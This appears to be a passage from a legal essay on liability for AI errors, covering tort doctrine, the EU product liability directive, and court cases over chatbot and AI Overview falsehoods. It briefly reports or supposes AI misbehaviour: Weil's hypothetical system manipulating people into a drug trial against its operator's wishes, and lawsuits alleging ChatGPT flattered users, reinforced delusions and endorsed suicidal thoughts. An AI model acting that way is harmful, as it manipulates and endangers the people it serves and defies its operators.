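A company could be liable for omitting the check even if no other company used it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo, and the court held that leaving it out breached the duty of care.

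A company that negligently skipped the first check could owe damages for more harm than the check would have prevented. The check would have caught 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong answers, but often nobody could tell which ones. Civil courts generally ask whether the negligence more likely than not caused the harm, and each victim could point to a 60% chance that the check would have helped, so all 10,000 might win. If the check caught only 40% of errors, they might all lose. Neither result is certain, because some courts are reluctant to decide cases on statistics alone.

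Under strict liability, the company would pay for the harm in every row of the table. It would still buy only the first check, which gives it the lowest total cost, $6 million. The second check costs more than the harm it prevents.

The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to offer the service. Suppose the chatbot is worth $3 million a year to the company after paying for the first check. Under negligence, the company keeps the $3 million while its users lose $4 million. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the $4 million and would lose $1 million overall, so it would withdraw the service.

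In principle, a judge could get the same result from Hand's formula by treating withdrawal as a precaution that costs $3 million and prevents $4 million of harm. Courts rarely do this. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have released an AI system it did not fully understand.

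Real cases lack such exact figures. The company usually knows its own error rate and what a check would cost, while the person suing has to find out. The harm from one wrong answer can range from nothing to a death, which makes L hard to estimate before anyone has been hurt.

### When an unavoidable risk helps a defendant

American product liability law, which holds manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, gives companies more direct ways to argue that a danger was unavoidable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a mixture, varying by state, of strict rules and rules closer to negligence, although people often call it strict.

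Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects. If one car in a million leaves the factory with a cracked brake pipe, the maker has to pay for the resulting injuries, however good its inspections were. For design defects, which affect every car of that model, many courts ask whether the maker could have reduced the danger by using a reasonable alternative design. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, adopted this test in 1998 in its influential summary of product law. If nobody could have designed a safer product at a reasonable cost, the injured person usually loses.

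A false answer from a chatbot looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, because every user uses the same model and its tendency to err comes from how developers built it. An injured user might therefore have to describe a better design. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that this could be impossible for some victims. An AI product can involve data collectors, annotators, model developers and several other companies, and even an expert with full access to the records may be unable to trace what went wrong.

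Sometimes, however, the alternative is fairly simple. The company could have made its chatbot say "I don't know" more often. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which is evidence that this is feasible. The company could respond that such a chatbot would also withhold many correct answers. Both sides would then be arguing about a trade-off, which a proof that errors are inevitable would not settle.

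An older rule gives defendants more protection. In 1965 the same institute added a note, comment k, about "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its main example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injuries. Because untreated rabies was almost always fatal, the institute considered the vaccine not defective if it was properly made and came with a proper warning.

Comment k applies only if the danger is unavoidable, the product is valuable enough to justify it, and the maker warns about it. An AI system that finds tumours might qualify if it saved many lives and doctors knew how often it was wrong. A chatbot that invents legal cases would be less likely to qualify, because a lawyer can look up real cases in a database.

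All these arguments matter only if AI systems count as products. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that American courts had mostly held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. Some courts have since let product liability claims over chatbots proceed.

### When it hurts one

A claim that nobody can make a system safe can also help the person suing. American law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Courts consider how large the danger is, how common and valuable the activity is, and how far reasonable care can reduce the danger. If much danger remains despite reasonable care, that is a reason to impose strict liability.

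A company that told the court that no amount of care could make its AI safe would therefore help prove part of its opponent's case. It could still argue that the remaining risk was small, since most false statements by chatbots do not injure anyone.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most capable AI systems could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, since few companies do it and the harm could be very large. But they note that courts hesitate to add to the list of such activities and usually don't apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. That limit might matter less for an AI system that runs on the developer's own computers, because the system never leaves the developer's control.

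### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union has chosen strict product liability for AI, with limits on which products it covers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It applies to software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Older products stay under the old rules unless a large enough update makes them count as new.

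The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product can keep learning after its release. A product is not defective merely because somebody later sells a better one.

The Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting it, give the reasons for these rules. Under Recital 32 in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text prepared for signature, a manufacturer that builds a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should have to pay for any harm that results. This is close to a direct reply to Matthias. Under another recital, a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable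 side effect, so a notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes will not be enough to make a defective chatbot safe.

The Directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

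A further presumption applies when technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove the defect, or its link to the harm, even after disclosure. The injured person then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. In a case about AI, they do not have to explain how the system works or why its workings make the link hard to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut all of these presumptions, but if it argues that nobody can explain why the system acted as it did, it helps the injured person show that proof was excessively difficult.

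The Directive's limits mostly concern the kind of harm. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover purely financial losses. If the 4,000 people who got wrong answers in the example each lost $1,000 on a bad investment, they could recover nothing under the Directive and would have to rely on a contract or national negligence law. The EU considered a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier but, as Kierans and colleagues note, abandoned it in early 2025.

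Chatbots also raise a question about information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, because it is software whose function is to produce answers. Courts will have to decide whether the harm came from the software or from the information.

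### Defects that nobody could find

A manufacturer can still escape liability with the development-risk defence by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge does not matter. Luxembourg and Finland did not allow the defence under the old rules, and member states may keep such exceptions or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

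Whether the defence helps AI companies depends on what counts as discovering a defect. A company may know that its chatbot gives some false answers without being able to tell which ones. Courts faced a similar problem decades ago in cases about defective bottles and infected blood.

In *VI ZR 158/94* (1995), the BGH, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on the case of a nine-year-old girl who was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar in 1990 when a bottle exploded. The glass had a very fine crack, which the factory had missed even though it used the latest technology and inspected its bottles seven times.

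The German judges held that the bottle was defective because people expect a bottle not to explode, even if the factory cannot detect every crack. They also rejected the development-risk defence because everyone in the industry already knew that glass bottles could crack. HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996), a bulletin from a federation of German accident insurers, summarizes the ruling as limiting the defence to design defects. Austria's supreme court (OGH) likewise held in *4Ob87/97s* (1997) that it did not matter whether a manufacturer could have avoided or detected a fault that made the cap of a water bottle fly off.

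The English blood case was more difficult, because the product saved lives and the supplier had to provide it. In the High Court's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), 114 people sued after blood transfusions or blood products infected them with hepatitis C. About one bag in a hundred carried the infection. Doctors knew of the risk, but for part of the period nobody had a test for the virus. The blood authorities argued that the public could expect only that they had taken all reasonable precautions.

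Mr Justice Burton disagreed. He ruled that a court should not consider whether the producer could have avoided the danger when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect. Otherwise, he thought, the court would have to investigate the producer's conduct much as it does in a negligence case, and the law on defective products would be "toothless" and "pointless". The patients had received no warning, and he did not accept that they expected to take a chance on being harmed.

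He also rejected the development-risk defence. In his view, it protects a producer only from liability for dangers nobody knows about. Once anyone has published the danger in accessible form, a producer that keeps selling the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are affected.

The case is an imperfect example of unavoidable harm. The High Court's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001) shows that Burton also considered what would follow if he was wrong about the law. He found that the authorities could have materially reduced infections by taking precautions from March 1988, and could have detected the virus in individual donations from March 1990. The patients would therefore have had a strong case even if avoidability did matter. Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001) records that the government decided not to appeal, partly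 to spare the patients more uncertainty, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning.

Other judges have reached different results. In a case decided by an Amsterdam court in 1999, a patient had caught HIV from donated blood because the donor had been infected too recently for any test to detect the virus. The blood supplier put the chance of this at one in a million. The court found that the blood was defective but accepted the development-risk defence, so the patient lost. Several American states went further and protected blood suppliers by statute. Illinois did so soon after its supreme court held in 1970 that a hospital could be strictly liable for infected blood even if it had no way to detect the infection.

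Two later English cases about artificial hips cast doubt on the first part of Burton's ruling. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a steel implant had broken three years after surgery. Mr Justice Hickinbottom said that safety is relative and that no medical product is completely safe. He thought that how easily a producer could have reduced a danger might, in some cases, affect how much safety the public could expect. Mrs Justice Andrews agreed with him in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), where 312 patients sued over implants with metal surfaces that rubbed together and shed tiny particles. She compared the implants with others that surgeons could have used at the time, and the patients failed to prove that theirs were abnormally dangerous. The judges found neither implant defective, so neither outcome depended on the development-risk defence.

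### What these cases mean for AI

Burton treated each bag of blood as a separate product and compared the infected bags with the clean ones. This approach doesn't fit software well, because every user of a chatbot has the same product, including its tendency to make errors. A court would probably have to ask what error rate the public is entitled to expect, which makes the hip cases a closer comparison than the bottles. If avoidability is relevant, a company could use evidence about the limits of current technology to argue that nobody should expect a perfect chatbot. Burton would have excluded that evidence but would still have compared the chatbot with others on the market.

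Publicity about hallucinations can both help and hurt a company's case. If people know and accept that chatbots make false statements, they may be entitled to expect less safety, and the chatbot may not be defective. But the same publicity makes it nearly impossible to claim, under the development-risk defence, that nobody could have discovered the problem. A company that supported this defence with a paper proving that hallucination is inevitable would be submitting evidence that scientists already knew about the danger.

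The defence is more promising for new kinds of failure, such as an AI agent that does something dangerous only when it interacts with another company's agent. The result may depend on how broadly the court describes the danger. Scientists have known for years that AI agents sometimes behave unexpectedly, but perhaps nobody knew about the particular way these two agents interact. German judges have been fairly strict about this. In a later ruling, reproduced in part in Burckhardt (2013), they explain that the test is whether anyone could have recognized the general danger of the chosen design, rather than the specific fault in one item. They still have to decide how broadly to define that general danger.

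Companies also keep much of their AI safety research private. In 1997 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice wrote that a single scientist's published warning could be enough to defeat the defence, but that a manufacturer need not know about a study that appeared only in a local journal in Manchuria. Burton suggested that unpublished research kept inside a company's own laboratory might be a better example of inaccessible knowledge. On that view, if one developer secretly discovered a flaw, its competitors could still use the defence. It would be strange if the developer that discovered the flaw could use it too, though that developer could at least be sued for negligence.

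The new Directive also narrows the defence for software by making it depend on what scientists knew while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send out updates generally keeps control. If scientists discover a problem a year after release, when an AI company could still fix it, the company may be unable to rely on what they knew on the day of release.

### The case for strict liability

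Weil wants American courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Like many companies, he starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. In 2024 Anthropic suggested to California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil replied that if safety is an unsolved problem, following best practice may not be nearly enough, and a responsible company might have to wait. Having to pay for all the harm gives a company a reason to consider waiting that a best-practice standard does not.

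He also argues that no set of rules, except a global ban on models above some level of ability, could "ensure safety", so governments need liability. This impossibility claim has the same weakness as the companies' arguments, because rules that cannot ensure safety could still improve it. Van der Merwe and colleagues would prefer to have both regulation and liability, but if they could have only one, they would choose regulation, because courts are slow and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

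Critics of strict liability think it is unfair to make a company pay when it has done everything anyone knows how to do. This objection relies on the maxim about impossibility, but somebody has to bear the loss, and the injured person usually had even less control over the system than the company did. Critics also argue that courts could get the same results by setting a very high standard of care. That might work for checks and tests, but it would not make a company consider withdrawing a service unless courts were also willing to ask whether the company should have offered it at all.

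A stronger objection is that a company pays for all the harm under strict liability but receives only part of the benefit. In the earlier example, the chatbot was worth $3 million to the company and caused $4 million of harm. If it also gave its users $2 million of benefits they did not pay for, it would do more good than harm, but strict liability would still lead the company to withdraw it unless it could charge more. Weil expects customers to pay higher prices for AI that is worth the danger. That is plausible when a business is buying software, but less so when the benefits reach people who are not customers, such as patients who gain from a scientific discovery.

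Strict liability also does little to prevent the disasters that worry Weil most. If a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, they lose no more from a disaster that costs $1 trillion than from one that costs $10 billion. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial, against the wishes of the company using the system. The trial harms only a few people, but it suggests that the system might do something far worse.

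If there were 1,000 such warnings for every $1 trillion disaster, courts could add $1 billion to the damages for each warning, and the company would face the full expected cost of the disaster in advance. If there were only ten, courts would have to add $100 billion for each, ten times what the company could pay.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. A patient with $1 million in injuries could not expect another $1 billion because of a disaster that never happened. Weil admits that his proposal depends on warnings being much more common than disasters. If warnings are rare, he thinks governments may need to consider requiring approval before AI systems are released, as they do for new drugs.

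## How have courts answered the claim that AI errors cannot be eliminated?

In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT. A year later a court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false statements about two publishers. Both companies had pointed out that such systems sometimes make mistakes. That argument supported one of the three grounds on which OpenAI won, but it barely helped Google, mainly because the publishers wanted a court order rather than money.

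### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a news site about gun rights, and was then on the foundation's board. When he pasted in parts of the text, the summary was accurate. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. When he entered the link again, it summarized a different case, about embezzlement from the foundation. On his next attempt, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a friend of Riehl's who hosts two national radio shows about gun rights.

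The embezzlement case did not exist, and Riehl already had the real document. Within about an hour and a half he knew the story was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters typed the same words into ChatGPT but could not get it to repeat the mistake. Walters sued for defamation a month later.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) cited an expert, Jules White, who considered it "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a language model might make this kind of error. He also said it was "not technically feasible" for a developer to monitor the accuracy of answers, because the model writes them within seconds and checking them in real time would undercut its main benefits. This second claim is partly about how attractive the product would be, since a slower one that checked its answers might be possible. OpenAI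 put both claims in its account of the facts and organized its legal argument around other points.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a law firm's summary, describes three grounds, each of which was enough to decide the case:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the story as fact. ChatGPT's replies had stated that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began. OpenAI had also warned users about false answers, and Riehl knew this one was wrong.
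2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence of negligence, and as a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
3. Walters had suffered no loss, as he admitted under oath. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The argument about unavoidable errors belongs to the second ground. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. Cason replied that a developer would then be liable for any mistaken output, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog). That would be strict liability, she wrote, and Walters had to prove negligence.

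The judge was right to reject the rule that Walters proposed. A surgeon knows that some operations will fail, and is not negligent merely for operating. But her answer does not settle whether OpenAI could reasonably have prevented this kind of error. ChatGPT had just stated that it could not open the link. Walters could have called an expert to explain how OpenAI might have trained it to keep giving that answer. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and did not try to rebut White, who described OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading".

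Goldman points out that OpenAI is so prominent that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Courts can require more care than an industry customarily takes, as the 1932 tugboat case shows, but Walters gave Judge Cason no reason to do so.

The unpredictability of language models helped OpenAI more directly on actual malice. AEI, an American think tank, quotes Cason's finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer would probably be false. Courts developed the actual malice test for writers and editors, who can know that a sentence is false before they publish it, but nobody at OpenAI reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. A public figure will therefore rarely prove actual malice, except perhaps where a company has ignored an earlier complaint about the same falsehood.

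As a trial court ruling, Cason's decision does not bind other judges. A review of the case a year later by Inforrm, a media law blog, mentions no appeal.

### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 somebody searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, and the German word for "scam". Google's search box suggests that word after the shop's name. Above the links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from the search results. It began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, including luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The model had apparently mixed up information about the publisher and other companies.

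The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form, which their lawyers then used. Eight days later, a search still produced much the same text. The publishers applied for a preliminary injunction, and the Munich Regional Court I granted most of it on 28 May (LG München I, 2026). Google can now be fined up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order.

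Google relied on two earlier rulings by the BGH, the court that decided the exploding bottle case. In 2018 the BGH held that a search engine does not have to check web pages before listing them, and must act only when somebody points out an obvious violation. Its first main reason was that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it usually cannot investigate what they say, and a general duty to check would hardly be practical. The second was that people need search engines to make sense of the internet, so the law should not impose duties that threaten the existence of search engines. In 2013 the BGH had taken a similar approach to the search terms Google suggests as people type.

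The BGH had thus accepted something close to an impossibility claim, but for a service it considered essential to society. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews.

On the first, they distinguished checking whether a web page is true from checking whether a summary matches its sources. Google can do the second without contacting anyone, because it already has the pages. In this case, a comparison would have shown that the law firm's article was about somebody else.

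The judges said that a search engine does not need AI Overviews because links alone make the internet usable. Google's lawyers had argued at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines at all. The judges noted that Google had neither explained this claim nor given evidence for it.

The judges also reasoned that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, as under the older rule, victims of less obvious ones would have nobody to sue. Someone defamed by an ordinary web page can sue its author, but no website had made these claims about the publishers. The judges therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements. They did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only after a complaint, because Google had received one in this case.

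That open point matters a great deal to Google. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. If Google withheld every summary that its sources did not support, it would lose correct summaries amounting to about half of the total (0.91 × 0.56 ≈ 0.51). Checking only the summaries that people complain about would be far less of a burden.

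Google also argued that the dispute was over because its system had since changed the text, which now told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firms. The judges still saw a risk of repetition. In Germany, a party usually removes that risk by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the statements, and Google had not signed one. Even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure that its algorithms would not produce the statements again, and this uncertainty supported the injunction.

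The order covers only particular statements about two companies, so Google could probably comply by switching off summaries in searches for their names, even if it cannot eliminate AI errors. German courts also fine a company for breaking an injunction only if it was at fault. If a banned statement reappeared, Google could still argue that it had done everything it reasonably could.

Google won on two points. The judges would not stop it from saying that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had not shown it was false. They also refused to ban a statement about dubious subscription sales, because it did not appear in either summary. Google must pay 80% of the court costs.

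The ruling is not final. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal. Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews were accurate.

### Why the results differ

| | Georgia | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy sought | Damages | An order to stop |
| Fault required | Actual malice, or at least negligence | None |
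| Who could see the statement | One user, who knew it was wrong | Anyone who made the search |
| Complaint before the case | None | By letter, email and online form |
| Evidence about preventing errors | An expert report that nobody rebutted | An assertion without support |

The remedy explains much of the difference. An injunction governs future conduct, so a court can order a company to stop doing something without finding that it was careless. If the publishers had sued for lost sales, German law would normally have required them to prove that Google was at fault, and Google could have used evidence like White's. Walters could not easily have sought an injunction in Georgia, because American courts are reluctant to forbid anyone to repeat a statement.

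The publishers' complaints also weakened any argument that errors are unpredictable. Once Google had been told what was wrong, it had to deal with only a short list of false statements rather than foresee every one its system might make. OpenAI, by contrast, first heard of its error when Walters sued.

Better evidence might have changed the reasoning in both cases. An expert for Walters could have described a practical safeguard, and Google could have tried to show what checking its summaries would cost. But Walters would still have lost, because he had suffered no harm and Riehl had not been misled.

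### Warnings as a defence

Below the box where Riehl typed his questions, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI also told customers in its terms of use to check ChatGPT's answers. Cason gave these warnings considerable weight. Google's lawyers argued similarly in Munich that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links.

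The Munich judges replied that the summary read like a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. German courts have long held newspapers responsible for front-page claims that readers could correct by reading the article inside, and the judges applied the same reasoning. They added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This is a good reply to any company that advertises its product as a way to save time but argues in court that users should have verified the results.

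A clearer warning might have helped Google, but only to a point. The warning is for the user, but the person whose reputation suffers may never have used the product or agreed to its terms. A warning protects that person only if readers discount what they read. Riehl was an experienced user with the true document in front of him, whereas someone deciding whether to order a book is more likely to see the word "scam" and shop elsewhere.

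OpenAI at one stage went further and suggested that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really count as statements of fact, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. Cason did not need to decide that question, because she considered only what a reader in Riehl's position would have believed. Goldman observes that if warnings always defeat such claims, there is no point in bringing them. Inforrm says courts may give warnings less weight as people come to trust AI more.

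### Other German rulings

The Frankfurt Regional Court considered AI Overviews before the Munich court did. In September 2025, as PPC Land reports, it accepted in principle that a false summary could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the summary was not false. It therefore did not have to decide whether Google could excuse an error as unavoidable.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for their AI systems' output. He cites the Frankfurt and Munich rulings, one from Hamburg about something a chatbot made up, and one from Hamm about a clinic. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of AI Overviews.

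In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to Google AI Overviews that named cheap imitations of its scents. The judges held that Google was not using the company's trademarks itself. They reasoned that users recognize an AI Overview as a summary of search results, and that its content depends on what others have published, over which Google has no decisive influence. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds this view closer to how AI search works in practice.

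The Berlin judges were applying trademark law, which asks whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication. Nobody had argued that the model invented the imitations, and the perfume company said it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint. The judges' reasoning is persuasive when a summary repeats what websites say, but much weaker when the summary makes a claim that appears on none of them, because the claim cannot be traced to anyone else's publication.

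The Hamm case dealt most directly with a company's claim that it could not control its AI. A cosmetic clinic run by two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 the chatbot falsely described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued, and the clinic replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its training material contained no such claims, and that a careful business would have had no reason to expect these answers.

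On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court ruled against the clinic. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the decision as rejecting the idea that a chatbot is a third party. The judges accepted that nobody at the clinic had controlled the individual answers. But after the association complained, the clinic had its programmers instruct the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and add a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The false answers then stopped, which the judges took to show that the clinic had had enough control all along.

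An injunction against a specific statement requires only a narrow guarantee. The clinic could guarantee that its chatbot would never use a certain word, even though it could not guarantee that the chatbot would never make a false statement. With the filter in place, the chatbot could no longer describe any doctor as a specialist, even one who was. The ruling may still be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to the BGH, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it as not final in June.

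### Pending cases

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) supports holding companies responsible for what their AI systems say, as the law would if employees had written the same words. He cites a Canadian tribunal's ruling against Air Canada, which had refused to honour a discount its chatbot promised and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Schneier calculates that if a tenth of AI Overviews contain mistakes, Google produces 16,000 faulty ones every second. This estimate is too high because he assumes that every search produces an overview, but even a small fraction of that number would leave many people with possible claims. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender, and the case was still pending in June 2026. Meta settled an American defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck in August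 2025, so that case produced no ruling on whether a company can excuse such errors.

The most serious American cases are about deaths. A California court is handling a group of lawsuits against OpenAI together. According to the National Law Review, users and relatives allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. Other families have sued OpenAI over a murder-suicide and over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025.

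Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* identifies a recurring allegation in these cases that developers trained chatbots to keep conversations going by agreeing with the user, so that a chatbot may encourage someone in distress when it should challenge them or end the conversation. The plaintiffs are generally not complaining about factual errors. If they can prove this allegation, a theorem about unavoidable false statements will be no defence, because a developer can choose to reward something other than agreement. OpenAI could still argue that nobody knows how to make a chatbot respond safely to every person in distress. Most of the cases are at an early stage, so courts have had little opportunity to consider that argument.

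Walters lost on negligence partly because he had no evidence of what OpenAI could have done differently. Another article in the National Law Review predicts that the California plaintiffs will likely demand OpenAI's internal safety tests and product plans. Those records could show whether OpenAI's staff had identified a safer design before the deaths and, if so, why the company did not use it.

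## How do current AI liability proposals deal with the absence of guarantees?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, wanted to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The version legislators debated that July required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not create an unreasonable risk of such a catastrophe. The duty also covered copies others had altered, unless they had spent heavily on the changes.

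Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse because no developer can "predict every possible use of their model". Her premise is true, but the bill did not require such predictions. It defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty".

Companies still had a reason to worry about the phrase, because a developer could act carefully and still be unable to give assurance about the result. It might, for example, run every known test and still not know whether its model would help someone build a weapon. In August Wiener changed the duty to "reasonable care", the standard negligence law already used, and dropped the threat of perjury charges against developers who made false statements to the state. The final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

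Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He complained that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". His worry that the public would expect too much of the bill was almost the opposite of Li's objection that it demanded too much of developers. The argument about impossible assurances had changed the bill's wording, but Newsom did not give it as a reason for the veto.

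### Disclosure instead of assurance

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list SB 53 among recent legal frameworks that address losing control of an AI system.

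A company can comply with SB 53 while admitting that it does not know how to make its model safe. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and injured people gain no new right to sue. But the plans that companies publish under the law may help injured people indirectly, because a company that ignored its own plan would find it hard to convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care. This also gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague.

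Another California law from 2025, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. An analysis for the California Legislature had warned that a defendant could argue that "the system's independence absolves them" when an AI system misdiagnoses a patient or defames someone. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

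In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took an approach similar to SB 53's. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes their discussion draft as a mix of transparency rules, audits and limits on state law. Those limits would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said then that the draft would create "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems", but by October she was proposing something much tougher.

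### Who has to prove what

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would go beyond disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks", which would require them to try to prevent those risks but not to guarantee success.

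The bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. When Stan wrote, the senators had not published the bill's text or decided who would run the safety tests.

The absence of guarantees matters much more when a government can block releases. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe, and proving one dangerous before it has hurt anyone is often just as hard. A developer that had to prove safety might therefore never be able to release its best models, and a government that had to prove danger might never be able to block one.

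Anthropic has proposed a version of the second rule. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require the firms that evaluate models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Doubt about a model's safety would therefore count in favour of releasing it. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

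In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, organized a public statement that comes closer to demanding a guarantee than any of the bills does. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, though scientific consensus is not a proof.

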